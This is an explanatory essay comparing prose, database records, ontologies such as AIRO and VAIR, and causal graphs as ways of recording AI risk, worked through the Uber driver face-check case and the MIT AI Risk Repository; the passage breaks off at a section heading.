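# Databases, causal graphs and prose as ways of representing AI risk

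## The same risk as a paragraph, a record and a graph

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence write down what they know in three main forms: prose, typed records and causal graphs. Prose includes reports, essays and scenarios in which an author argues in continuous sentences. A typed record is a database entry of a declared kind, such as a risk, an incident or a countermeasure, with a fixed set of fields. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another represents a claim that the first affects the second, sometimes with a probability attached. Many of the same facts fit into any of these forms, but the forms differ in what a reader can easily do with them. People who work on AI risk disagree about which form deserves the effort.

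Uber's face check for drivers is a convenient example because the case is small, journalists and a regulator documented it, and three public collections of AI incidents include it.

### As a paragraph

Before starting work, Uber drivers and couriers take a selfie, which the company compares with their account photo. Uber calls this Real-Time ID Check and uses it to stop people from sharing accounts, since private hire drivers must pass a criminal record check to get their licence. For some drivers, the comparison failed even though the right person was holding the phone. After two failures in a row, they could lose their account and, if they carried passengers, their licence too. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, lost his Uber Eats account in 2021 over what the company called "continued mismatches". He brought a race discrimination claim, later got his access back, and settled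 with Uber in March 2024. Uber maintains that people, not just software, review such decisions.

The prose version can express a fair amount of doubt. It uses "could cost" and "maintains" because the sources disagree about what happens between a bad selfie and a lost account. In the BBC's *Legal action over alleged Uber facial verification bias*, Uber says that a person looks at any selfie the software cannot match. If that person sees no match either, the driver waits 24 hours and someone reviews the next attempt. Uber deactivates the account only after that, and the driver can appeal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator that helped to pay for Manjang's case, says in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that he lost his access after a failed check and an "automated process", and had no effective way to challenge the decision. *AI Risk Ontologies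 for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) does not mention reviewers in its description, which says that two consecutive failures end the contract and the driver also loses their licences.

### As a record

A record is one entry in a database, and a field is a named slot in that entry. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *AIRO*, a paper of 2022, had already put the case into the fields of AIRO, a formal vocabulary for AI risk. These are some of the fields, with the values they entered, lightly reworded:

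| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| AI system | Uber's Real-Time ID Check |
| Purpose | Biometric identification of drivers, to decide on ending contracts |
| Domain | Employment |
| Risk source | Bias in the training of the algorithm |
| Risk | Inaccuracy in identifying drivers of Black, Asian or minority ethnic background |
| Consequence | Failure to identify some of these drivers |
| Impact | Unfair dismissal |
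| Severity | N/A |
| Control | Manual review |

A control is an intervention meant to lower the risk. The table's schema defines which kinds of record exist, which fields each kind has, and how records may link to one another. Severity is marked "N/A" because the schema has a field for it, but Golpayegani and colleagues found nothing about it in their sources. The field makes this gap visible, whereas few readers will have noticed that the paragraph above also omits severity.

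Other databases use different schemas. The AI Incident Database lists Manjang's case as *Incident 265*, dated 1 April 2021. The entry names the company that allegedly deployed the system and the people it allegedly harmed, and has fields for the main cause ("AI"), the timing ("Post-deployment") and the intent ("Unintentional"). The entry by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has fields for the principles at stake, the industries, the people affected ("Workers"), the types of harm and the technical task. Neither entry has a field for the human reviewers, although much of the dispute was about them.

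The two entries also differ on whether the discrimination is established. The AI Incident Database uses the word "alleged" throughout. OECD's *Uber Eats Settles After AI Facial Recognition Discriminates Against Driver* (2024) includes an AI-generated note that treats the payout and the legal claim as confirmation that the system caused discriminatory harm. That goes too far, because a settlement is not a finding. Nobody disputes that Manjang lost access to his work for a time, but no tribunal ever decided whether the software was racially biased, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, points out.

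A taxonomy is a set of categories, usually in levels, into which people or programs sort records. The AI Incident Database uses one from MIT with seven domains of risk and 23 subdomains. A program put Manjang's case in the domain "Discrimination and Toxicity", subdomain "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" (the page is labelled "Machine-Classified"). A taxonomy is only for sorting, so the category identifies the kind of harm but not where it came from or which control would address it.

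For that one needs an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of thing and the relations allowed between them, so that software can query and check the result. AIRO is an ontology. Its documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, defines a relation "has consequence" that starts at a risk and ends at a consequence, and a relation "has impact" that starts at a consequence and ends at an impact. With such relations a record breaks up into triples, statements made of a subject, a relation and an object:

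- Real-Time ID Check – has risk – inaccurate identification
- inaccurate identification – has consequence – driver not recognised

Both triples contain "inaccurate identification", which joins them. Many triples joined in this way form a knowledge graph, a set of entities with labelled links between them. Such a graph would make it easier to find incidents related to Incident 265. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 396*, transgender drivers report that Uber's check locked them out because their appearance had changed during transition. In its *Incident 418*, drivers in India report lockouts after a change of appearance or in low light. The graph could link all three incidents to a single entity for Real-Time ID Check, so that one query would find them all. The field for the implicated system in Incident 265 currently reads "Algorithmic management systems", so a search of that field for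 the name of the check would miss the incident.

### As a causal graph

The author of a causal graph leaves out everything except what makes what happen. Here is the Uber case with six nodes:

```
Software errs more often             Changed appearance
on darker-skinned faces              or poor light
           |                                |
           +---------------+----------------+
                           v
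          Software finds no match, twice in a row
                           |
                           v
              Account deactivated  <-----  INTERVENTION:
                           |               careful human review
                           v               of every mismatch
          Licence to drive for hire revoked
```

A node stands for an event, or for a quantity that can be higher or lower. An arrow is a claim that the node at its tail affects the node at its head: change the one, hold everything else steady, and the other becomes more or less likely. In a knowledge graph a link means whatever its label says. In a causal graph every arrow has this one meaning. (Fault trees and Bayesian networks, which come later, add logic and probabilities to drawings of this kind.)

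A reader can use the arrows to work out what each measure would affect. Careful reviewers would save accounts, and therefore licences, but the software would still reject just as many selfies. Better software would make every later step less likely, though drivers in bad light might still fail the check. A third option is to remove the last arrow, from the lost account to the lost licence, which would protect the licence but leave the account as exposed as before. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed Manjang, writes that Transport for London, the licensing authority, automatically revoked the licences of private hire drivers whom Uber had dismissed. Removing the arrow would have mattered to Imran Javaid Raja, a driver who told the BBC that he needed months to get his licence back, even though he had successfully contested Uber's decision. Computer Weekly's *Unionised drivers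 call on Microsoft to suspend Uber's Face API licences* reports that the union counted seven cases in which drivers lost their job and then their licence. For couriers such as Manjang, the graph ends one node earlier, with the lost account.

The graph above leaves out the names, the dates, the settlement and Uber's denial. The denial is the most serious omission because it disputes the graph's central causal claim. BCLP reports that Uber told the tribunal that human error unrelated to Manjang's race, not the software, had caused his loss of access. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), the judge refused to strike out the claim, and the parties settled before the final hearing. The graph shows the human reviewer as a safeguard, but in Uber's account the reviewer caused the harm. The two accounts are closer than they sound. If a person looks at a selfie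 only after the software has rejected it, then both the rejection and the reviewer's mistake were necessary for Manjang to lose access. But the graph has no node for a reviewer's mistake, so someone who sees only the graph would not learn that the parties had argued about one.

An arrow also commits its author to an order in time. The ADCU claims that a court condition on Uber's London licence, which obliged the company to confirm who was driving, "facilitated the introduction" of the face check. In a sentence this passes easily. As an arrow it runs into the union's own dates, which have Uber introducing the system from March 2020 and the court setting the condition in September. The condition may have helped to keep the check in place or to spread it, but it cannot have started it. (Transport for London denies having required the system, according to Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges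 over its face biometric driver ID system*.)

### Three links that look alike

A line between two boxes may mean "causes", "supports the claim that" or merely "is related to". The Uber material contains all of these.

The page for Incident 396 used to list "similar incidents", which software had picked by comparing texts. The first was the crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That link is associative, since the two reports share a company and some vocabulary. Readers may find it useful, but the crash has nothing to do with why anyone failed a face check.

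The union's press release contains evidential links. It cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which, according to the union, software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify faces classified as African American or Asian than faces classified as white. Those tests support the claim that Uber's software errs more often on darker faces. How strongly they support it is debatable, because NIST may not have tested the same software on the same task. A diagram made entirely of such links, for and against, is called an argument map.

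The links in the graph above are causal. You can tell the three apart by imagining that the thing at the tail of the link is gone. Without the Arizona crash, the face check would be the same. Without NIST's tests, Manjang would still have lost his account, and the only difference would be that the union had a weaker case. If the software had accepted his selfies, he would have kept working.

Drawings easily mix these links, sometimes deliberately. AIRO's overview diagram links a system to its purpose and a risk to its consequence. By the definitions in *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, "has consequence" is causal and "has purpose" is descriptive, and the labels keep them apart. People drawing on a whiteboard usually drop the labels first, which can cause worse confusion than in the Arizona crash example, because evidence often runs against the direction of cause. The ADCU mentions that Microsoft,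 which supplied Uber's software, had stopped selling such software to US police departments. The union presents this as a result of the software's discriminatory effect, so a causal arrow would run from the errors to the withdrawal. It also uses the withdrawal as evidence that the errors are real, and that arrow would run the other way. The same press release puts the withdrawal "in the wake of" the Black Lives Matter movement. The withdrawal is weaker evidence to the extent that Microsoft was responding to public pressure rather than to anything it knew about its error rates. An unlabelled line between the errors and the withdrawal would show neither the two directions nor the strength of the evidence.

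### What people want from a representation

A lawyer whose new client has lost an account in the same way wants to find what is already known about the check. A regulator may want to count such cases and compare them across companies or years. An engineer about to replace the matching software needs to trace what depends on it. The union needed to persuade a tribunal, the public, and Microsoft, which it asked to stop supplying Uber. Someone at Uber or Transport for London has to choose between interventions, with a budget that may cover better software or better reviewers but not both.

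Supporters of each form tend to focus on some of these jobs more than others. People who build databases argue that nobody can find, count or update risks scattered across hundreds of documents, so the risks belong in typed records. People who build ontologies add that records in separate databases are of limited use until the databases share a vocabulary. Modellers argue that choosing an intervention requires knowing what depends on what, and that a causal graph, preferably with probabilities, is the form in which others can inspect and correct that knowledge. Defenders of prose argue that the important risks are too new and too contested for fixed fields and bare arrows, which leave out qualifications that are often essential to understanding the risk.

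They part on four questions:

1. Do people reason better from a diagram than from a text?
2. How far can anyone trust the categories in the records and the numbers on the graphs?
3. Do language models make structure cheap, because they can fill in the fields and draw the arrows, or unnecessary, because they can answer questions from the prose directly?
4. Do the builders of these databases and graphs keep them up to date, and does anyone use them?

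## The case for typed records: catalogues of risks, incidents and mitigations

The people who build databases of AI risk start from the complaint that risks are named inconsistently. One author lists "privacy" as a risk and means that a model may leak sensitive details from its training data, while another means government surveillance. A search for "privacy" returns both, though they have little in common except the name. Authors also give one risk several names, so a search for any one name misses entries that use the others. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) calls these problems "jingle jangle fallacies", a term from psychology.

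Even the word "risk" has no agreed definition. The April 2025 edition of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, covers 65 lists of AI risks, only eight of which define the term. Six of the eight definitions combine the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and one multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The last, "the impact of uncertainty on objectives", would include beneficial effects as well as harmful ones.

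The cataloguers argue that when every author keeps a separate list, nobody can count how many lists include a given risk, find all the risks that arise before a system goes into use, or notice a risk that nearly every list omits. If a company builds its safety plan around a few risks, a reader without a fuller list to compare it with will have trouble seeing what the company left out.

### How MIT researchers collected 1,725 risks

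Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from other catalogues. Its makers searched for documents that already classified the risks of AI and extracted the individual risks from them.

In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. One condition for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records before stopping, which left 9,343 unread.

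The shortcut nearly missed one of four papers that the team already knew to be essential. The paper was still several thousand places down the queue, which the team put down to a bug. They switched to a different model, and the paper appeared within its first two suggestions. The team then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Since May 2024, people have recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the current total to 74.

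The team included only documents that proposed their own broad classification of AI risks. It excluded those about a single sector, tool or category of risk.

In the repository, a risk is one category or subcategory from a source's list, so "privacy risks" can be one row and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. The team copied each name and description as the source had it, with the page number, and did not merge entries that meant the same thing. For instance, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published three related lists between 2021 and 2023, and all three are in the repository. The total of 1,725 is therefore the number of times somebody listed a risk, and Slattery and colleagues overstate it when they write at one point of "1,725 distinct risks".

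The quotations and page numbers are the best thing about the design. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, every row links to its source and to the supporting passage. Anyone who doubts a row can go and look. Here is one from a list that Gipiškis and colleagues published in 2024, as a third-party site, PromptRiskDB, reproduces it:

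| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | Gipiškis and colleagues, 2024 |
| Row number | 62.02.02 |
| Name | AI |
| Description (opening words) | "A risk may be triggered by a human…" |
| Cause | 4 – Not coded |
| Domain | X.1 > Excluded |

This row is one of the failures, because the passage only makes a general remark that a human, an AI system or both together may set off a risk. It became a row because it had a heading ("AI") in the source. Whoever came to classify it set it aside, but such rows still count towards the total. The team could sort 1,480 rows by cause and 1,506 by domain. They discarded 87 that did not fit their definition of risk, and others were too vague, so the working size of the repository is nearer 1,500.

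### Sorting the rows by cause and by domain

The team built the repository's two taxonomies in the same way. They began with someone else's published taxonomy, tried to sort the rows into it, changed the categories where rows did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. This is quicker than starting from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues concede that the borrowed taxonomy acts as a "lens" on everything that follows.

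For causes they began with Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which asks when a system became dangerous and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or by the system's own doing. Three rounds of changes turned it into three questions:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
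- Timing: does the risk arise before deployment or after?

Each question also has the answer "other", which coders often needed. One source warns that the toolchain for building language models "could bring threats to the developed LLM". The coders entered "other" for entity because either a human or an AI might exploit the toolchain. Another source describes the electricity and cooling water that generative models use. The coders entered "other" for timing because this use occurs both before and after deployment. They relied on what each source said and tried not to guess what its author meant.

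The team's Causal Taxonomy sorts rows by the kind of cause they have, but it doesn't record causal links between them. Two rows with the same three answers may be unrelated.

The team began its list of domains with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list of six areas of risk from language models. The rows that most often didn't fit were about unsafe or malfunctioning systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The team expanded the list to include them, which resulted in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last column shows the share of documents in the April 2025 edition that covered each domain.

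| Domain | Subdomains | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 68% |
| Misinformation | false or misleading information; loss of consensus reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 71% |
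| Human-computer interaction | overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

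The domains overlap, so a coder must sometimes choose between several that fit a row. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or under malicious actors. The Uber case is labelled "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", but if the software errs more often on darker faces, "Unequal performance across groups" describes the fault at least as well. A single person coded each row of the repository, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the rows the same way.

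A smaller problem is that the paper and the website number the subdomains differently. Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud on the website, so anyone who matches data by number alone will confuse the two categories.

### What the table revealed

The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual documents range from 1 to 20. When the team released the first edition, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. By April 2025 the broadest document covered 19 subdomains, but the average was 8, the same as now.

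Some subdomains are nearly empty. Of the 74 documents, two discuss the welfare of AI systems and 7% discuss risks from interactions between AI systems. Of the coded rows, 62% concern risks that arise after deployment and 13% concern risks that arise before it. Slattery and colleagues worry that this imbalance may lead people to overlook risks that arise during development. The documents attribute risks to AI systems (42%) about as often as to humans (38%).

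The cataloguers' strongest argument is that combining lists exposes gaps that no single list could show. An author who names six kinds of risk can't tell from that list alone that it lacks eighteen others. A design team or an auditor can use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, and a researcher can look for those with little coverage.

A risk with few entries may still be studied elsewhere, because the team excluded documents that cover only one category of risk. Papers devoted to AI welfare therefore don't qualify, including one that Slattery and colleagues cite themselves (*Taking AI welfare seriously*, 2024). Their finding is only that general lists of AI risks leave AI welfare out.

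### Mentions and severity

There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking with the most frequently listed risks at the top.

One is that the number of rows depends on how finely an author likes to divide things. By the version history in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 documents yielded about 770 categories of risk. Nine more, added in April 2025, yielded about 600. A few authors with a taste for subcategories can thus shift every percentage in the database. Multi-agent risks filled 3% of the rows in that edition and competitive dynamics 1%, although only one document in twenty mentioned the former while one in five mentioned competition. Among the 65 documents was a report by Hammond and colleagues devoted to multi-agent risks, and it presumably supplied most of those rows. (How it passed the rule against documents on a single category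 is not obvious.)

People who compile lists of risks also read one another's lists. Twenty of the 65 documents were narrative surveys of existing literature, so ten mentions of a risk may all come from one original source. A newly noticed risk will have few mentions, however large it is.

Slattery and colleagues write that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review does not cover. But they also suggest that regulators could address "the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions" with training requirements and the 42% from AI systems with technical standards. This treats a share of database entries as a share of the problem, a mistake they warn against elsewhere.

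Their better reply is that the count measures the literature, and that measuring anything else first requires an agreed list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) uses the list for such a measurement. It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which panel members give estimates, see how the others answered, and may then revise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that, for each of the 24 subdomains, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

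The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if everyone carries on as now. With pragmatic measures, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The panel's severity ranking is very different from a ranking by number of mentions. The table lists the five risks the panel ranked most severe alongside some others, with each risk's share of rows and documents from April 2025.

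| Subdomain | Rows | Documents | In the panel's top five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | No |
| Toxic content | 8% | 33% | No |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 4% | 41% | Yes |
| False or misleading information | 3% | 37% | Yes |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | Yes |

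The five risks the panel rated most severe make up about 17% of the rows. Competitive dynamics, in which developers race one another and release unsafe systems, ranked second for severity but is among the least listed. The critics are therefore right about the counts, but the list was still worth having, as the cataloguers say, because without it there would have been no common set of questions to put to 272 people.

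The survey has its own weaknesses. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina alone caused, so the same 10% estimate could describe very different risks. The categories overlap here too. The repository's definition of dangerous capabilities includes developing weapons and cyber-offence, so panellists may have counted the same imagined disaster under two headings. The results are also opinions about the next few years from people who chose to answer a long questionnaire.

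### Databases of things that have happened

Incident databases record events rather than opinions or predictions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces the AI Incident Database to aviation safety databases, which exist so that others can learn from a failure before they repeat it. An incident entry is supported by a date, named companies and people, and usually some news reports, whereas a row in the risk repository is supported by an author and a page number.

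The editors' main difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide warns them not to mistake a later article, lawsuit or correction for a new incident. Manjang's lost Uber account and the settlement that followed therefore belong in one entry. The guide also asks editors to use canonical names and to list products in the field for implicated systems, so that field in Manjang's entry should name Real-Time ID Check.

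The database's reported size depends heavily on the unit counted. In their preprint, Slattery and colleagues report over 3,000 "real-world instances" in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, while Richards and colleagues (2025) report hundreds of failures. The larger figure probably counts news reports, several of which can concern one incident.

Some fields require annotators to make a judgement as well as record a fact. In an early set of 100 annotated incidents in the AI Incident Database, annotators found that harm had occurred in 41 and had nearly occurred in 15, and they could not tell for the other 44. They judged 72 to be accidents. A later set of fields breaks such judgements into smaller ones. One field, for example, records whether "tangible harm" occurred, and annotators are told to answer without considering whether an AI was involved, which other fields cover. Two annotators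 who disagree about an incident can then at least identify which judgement they disagree on.

Counting events has a similar problem to counting mentions. Google is the responsible party in 19 of those early entries and Tesla in five, but Google runs far more systems, and nobody knows how many hours of use either count covers. The counts also leave out incidents that no journalist hears of.

Other collections choose their entries differently. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository, includes controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. Their totals are therefore not comparable with those of the AI Incident Database or with each other. The MIT group also runs an Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it classifies reported incidents by the severity of the harm and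 the people affected, among other things, and uses the same risk domains as the group's risk repository.

The initiative's guidance asks AI assistants that use its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. The distinction matters for the panel's top five because an incident database will hold many cases of false information but none of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Someone who planned only from past incidents would prepare only for repeats. The risk repository has the opposite fault, since a row looks the same whether the harm occurs every day or one author has only imagined it.

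### A catalogue of countermeasures

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also catalogued mitigations. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the team collected 831 of them from 13 documents dated 2023 to 2025. They grouped the entries from four documents, tested the groups on another document and revised them, and went through this process three times. The resulting draft taxonomy has four categories (governance, technical safeguards, operational processes, and transparency) and 23 subcategories, and the team could sort all but 16 entries into it. Language models helped with the extraction until the team found that the models had missed some mitigations and invented others. People then checked the entries against the documents by hand.

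The catalogue can save a good deal of reading. An official who wants remedies for drivers in Manjang's position could find appeal processes among the examples in the subcategory "User Rights & Recourse" of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, then go to the documents that propose them.

The two largest subcategories, "Testing & Auditing" (127 entries) and "Risk Management" (125), are less helpful. The latter includes assessing whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, applying a particular method of hazard analysis, and doing due diligence before buying a generative AI system. The team says the category needs splitting up. It also worries that if the field counts almost any action as risk management, an organisation can do almost anything and claim to be managing its risks. The catalogue was useful here because collecting such different entries under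 one label made this problem clear.

The documents rarely mention model alignment, meaning technical methods that make a system follow human intentions, though the team thinks it matters a great deal for catastrophic risks. The team also warns that how often a mitigation appears does not show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it. Mitigations enter the database because they were proposed in a document, and in its guidance for AI assistants, the initiative asks them to distinguish a mitigation from evidence that it works.

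### What a row leaves out

Suppose someone entered the Uber case in the risk repository as Manjang's union sees it. The cause would be an AI system, the intent "unintentional", the timing "post-deployment" and the subdomain "Unequal performance across groups". Each value is reasonable, but together they leave out the chain of conditions shown in the causal graph of the case, from two failed matches to a revoked licence. A coder could put those conditions in the description, but they would then be prose, and nobody could filter by them.

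The strength of the evidence is also missing. A quotation and a page number show who made a claim, but not whether it is well supported. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 edition, seven were systematic reviews, seven rested on expert consultation, and 25 did not describe their method in detail, yet rows from all of them count equally. The AI Incident Database does better because its guide includes an instruction to record uncertainty, but editors record it in free-text notes.

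A reader who needs the conditions or evidence behind a row can follow it to the source page, but the connections between rows are often on no page at all. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture how risks interact, yet some of its definitions describe interactions. They define competitive dynamics as raising the chance that developers release "unsafe and error-prone systems", which makes it a cause of another subdomain, lack of robustness. The table lists the two separately, with no field to record that one leads to the other, and the expert panel had to rate them side by side. Its members can hardly have thought competition harmful in itself, so they presumably ranked it second because of the harm it leads to, and some of that harm will also be in their ratings of other risks.

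The missing links matter most between risks and mitigations. Many of the 831 entries do not name the risk they would reduce, so an organisation worried about misinformation cannot simply look up what to do about it. The MIT team says a mapping from risks to mitigations is necessary and points to Gipiškis and colleagues, who pair sources of risk with measures against them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, which gathers what its datasets hold on a subdomain onto a single page, according to *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*. A risk and a mitigation on the same page share a category, but someone still has to determine and record whether the mitigation would reduce that risk.

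## The case for shared vocabularies that link the databases

Suppose an official who has read about the Uber case wants to know which other systems could make the same mistake, where such mistakes have already harmed people, and what anyone has done about them. The answers are in three catalogues, one each for risks, incidents and mitigations. She can search each one separately, guessing what its editors call the problem. Shared vocabularies are meant to let her search all three at once. Software can do this only if it can match entries about the same risk across the catalogues, but one editor may have filed the Uber problem under discrimination, another under uneven performance, and a third under a countermeasure that isn't linked to any risk.

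Cybersecurity already has links of this kind. ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use, and the US standards institute NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls known as 800-53. MITRE's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* links the two with over 6,300 mappings. A security team can look up which controls are relevant to an attack it is worried about, or which attacks its controls don't address, without working out the correspondences itself. NIST (2023) hopes that such mappings will eventually form a single system of concepts for security and privacy. AI catalogues are harder to link, because a label such as "Risk Management" in the MIT list of mitigations covers far more than a typical security control.

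Joining catalogues in pairs also takes a lot of work. Nine catalogues make 36 pairs, and each pair needs its own table of equivalents. If the editors of each catalogue match their terms to one shared vocabulary, they need only nine tables. However, translating terms through the shared vocabulary loses any distinction that it lacks.

### AIRO and VAIR

AIRO, the ontology that supplied the fields for the Uber record, is one candidate for the shared vocabulary. It has 56 classes (kinds of thing, such as "AI system" or "risk") and 61 object properties (relations, such as "has risk"). Golpayegani and colleagues took most of these from the EU's AI Act, or from international standards where the Act gave no definition.

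Competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer, guided what went into AIRO. The four sets of questions cover whether the EU's AI Act counts a system as high-risk, what the system is meant for, what its documentation must contain about the system and its risks, and what goes into the EU's database of high-risk systems. A class that helps to answer none of them can be left out, which keeps the ontology from growing without end. The questions also make AIRO more suitable for companies and regulators dealing with the Act than for, say, forecasters of global catastrophes.

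The part of AIRO that deals with risk is a chain of four concepts. Golpayegani and colleagues tried it on VioGén, a system with which Spanish police estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again by the same person. Sorted by AIRO's definitions, the case looks roughly like this:

| Concept | Meaning in AIRO | In the VioGén case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination | Ambiguous questions in the form that victims answer |
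| Risk | A state of uncertainty that could lead to harm | The system may score the danger too low |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of the risk | Police give the victim no protection |
| Impact | What the consequence does to people, society or the environment | The attacker injures the victim again |

ISO, the international standards body, does not separate consequence from impact in this way. Golpayegani and colleagues added the distinction because ISO's risk standards are written from the point of view of an organisation and its objectives, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. A police force, for example, could meet all its own objectives while victims come to harm.

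Controls can act anywhere along the chain. ISO defines a control as something that maintains or modifies a risk, and AIRO widens this to measures that detect, reduce or remove a source, a risk, a consequence or an impact. Clearer questions would be a control on the source of VioGén's errors. Officers may also raise a score that looks too low, which is a control further along the chain. But according to an external audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, in most cases officers trusted the score despite warning signs. A record that lists the power to raise scores as a control would therefore be correct but would give a false sense of safety.

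AIRO has a class for purposes but no list of them. The lists are in its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which has 402 classes. These include 118 purposes, 44 risk sources and 20 controls, but only four consequences and five impacts. Much of this imbalance is due to the Act, because a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, so the purposes had to be detailed. The top-level classes and the lists were originally in one ontology. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and found that the top-level classes hardly changed while the lists beneath them kept changing. They therefore moved the lists into VAIR, which they can revise without affecting anyone who uses only AIRO.

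### An exam monitor in triples

Proctify is an imaginary product that Golpayegani and colleagues invented to show what the two vocabularies can do. It watches students through their webcams during online exams and tracks the position of the head and the direction of the gaze. A model decides whether the student is behaving suspiciously, for example by looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If so, the software alerts an instructor, who decides what to do. In plain words, some of the triples are:

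- Proctify – has domain – education
- Proctify – has purpose – detecting prohibited behaviour during a test
- Proctify – has AI user – instructor
- Proctify – has AI subject – student
- Proctify – has AI subject – other occupant
- Proctify – has risk – inaccuracy for darker skin
- Proctify – has control – bias testing

A regulator could search a database of such records for every system that detects prohibited behaviour in exams, and see whom each one monitors. The results would include Proctify, which monitors students and the "other occupant", presumably a flatmate or relative who walks past the camera. Someone describing the product from memory might easily forget that person. Software can also compare the domain, purpose, capability, user and subject with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers exam monitoring, and flag Proctify for a lawyer to check.

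Suppose the regulator asks which control addresses the inaccuracy for darker skin. Golpayegani and colleagues' listing attaches both the risk and the control to Proctify, but no triple joins the two. A reader could guess the link when there is one risk and one control, but not when there are ten risks and six controls. AIRO has a relation for the missing link, so an editor could add "bias testing – detects – inaccuracy for darker skin", and the query would then work. But the new triple would mean only that testing reveals the errors. It would not show whether anyone then corrects the model, or how many fewer students the software would wrongly flag.

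The listing has a second gap, which matters more for joining databases. The name of the risk is particular to this record. VAIR could not have supplied it, because none of the lists that make up its 402 classes is a list of risks. "Education" and the exam purpose do come from VAIR, so any other database that uses VAIR will have the same names for them. But another team could record the same risk as "skin-tone bias", and a search for either name would miss the other team's record unless both teams had also entered the same source or consequence.

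Some vocabularies for different laws have already been joined. Proctify films students' faces, so its provider must comply with data protection law as well as the AI Act. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) is a set of terms for describing how organisations handle personal data, maintained since 2019 by a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the DPVCG. Golpayegani and colleagues noticed that their terms overlapped with DPV's and proposed AIRO and VAIR to the group. The group created extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and enlarged its existing ones for technology and risk. DPVCG's *Risk Extension* describes a core vocabulary with separate extensions for subjects and for the laws of particular jurisdictions. A university could describe Proctify once and reuse the description under both laws. The group also had to accept each concept before adding it, so people outside the original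 team have examined the concepts that were added.

That review is useful because the other tests of AIRO and VAIR are weak. Golpayegani and colleagues modelled three cases themselves (Proctify, Uber and VioGén) and acknowledge that the set is limited. Software also checked both vocabularies for logical consistency, but a consistent vocabulary can still describe the world badly.

### Mapping one taxonomy onto another

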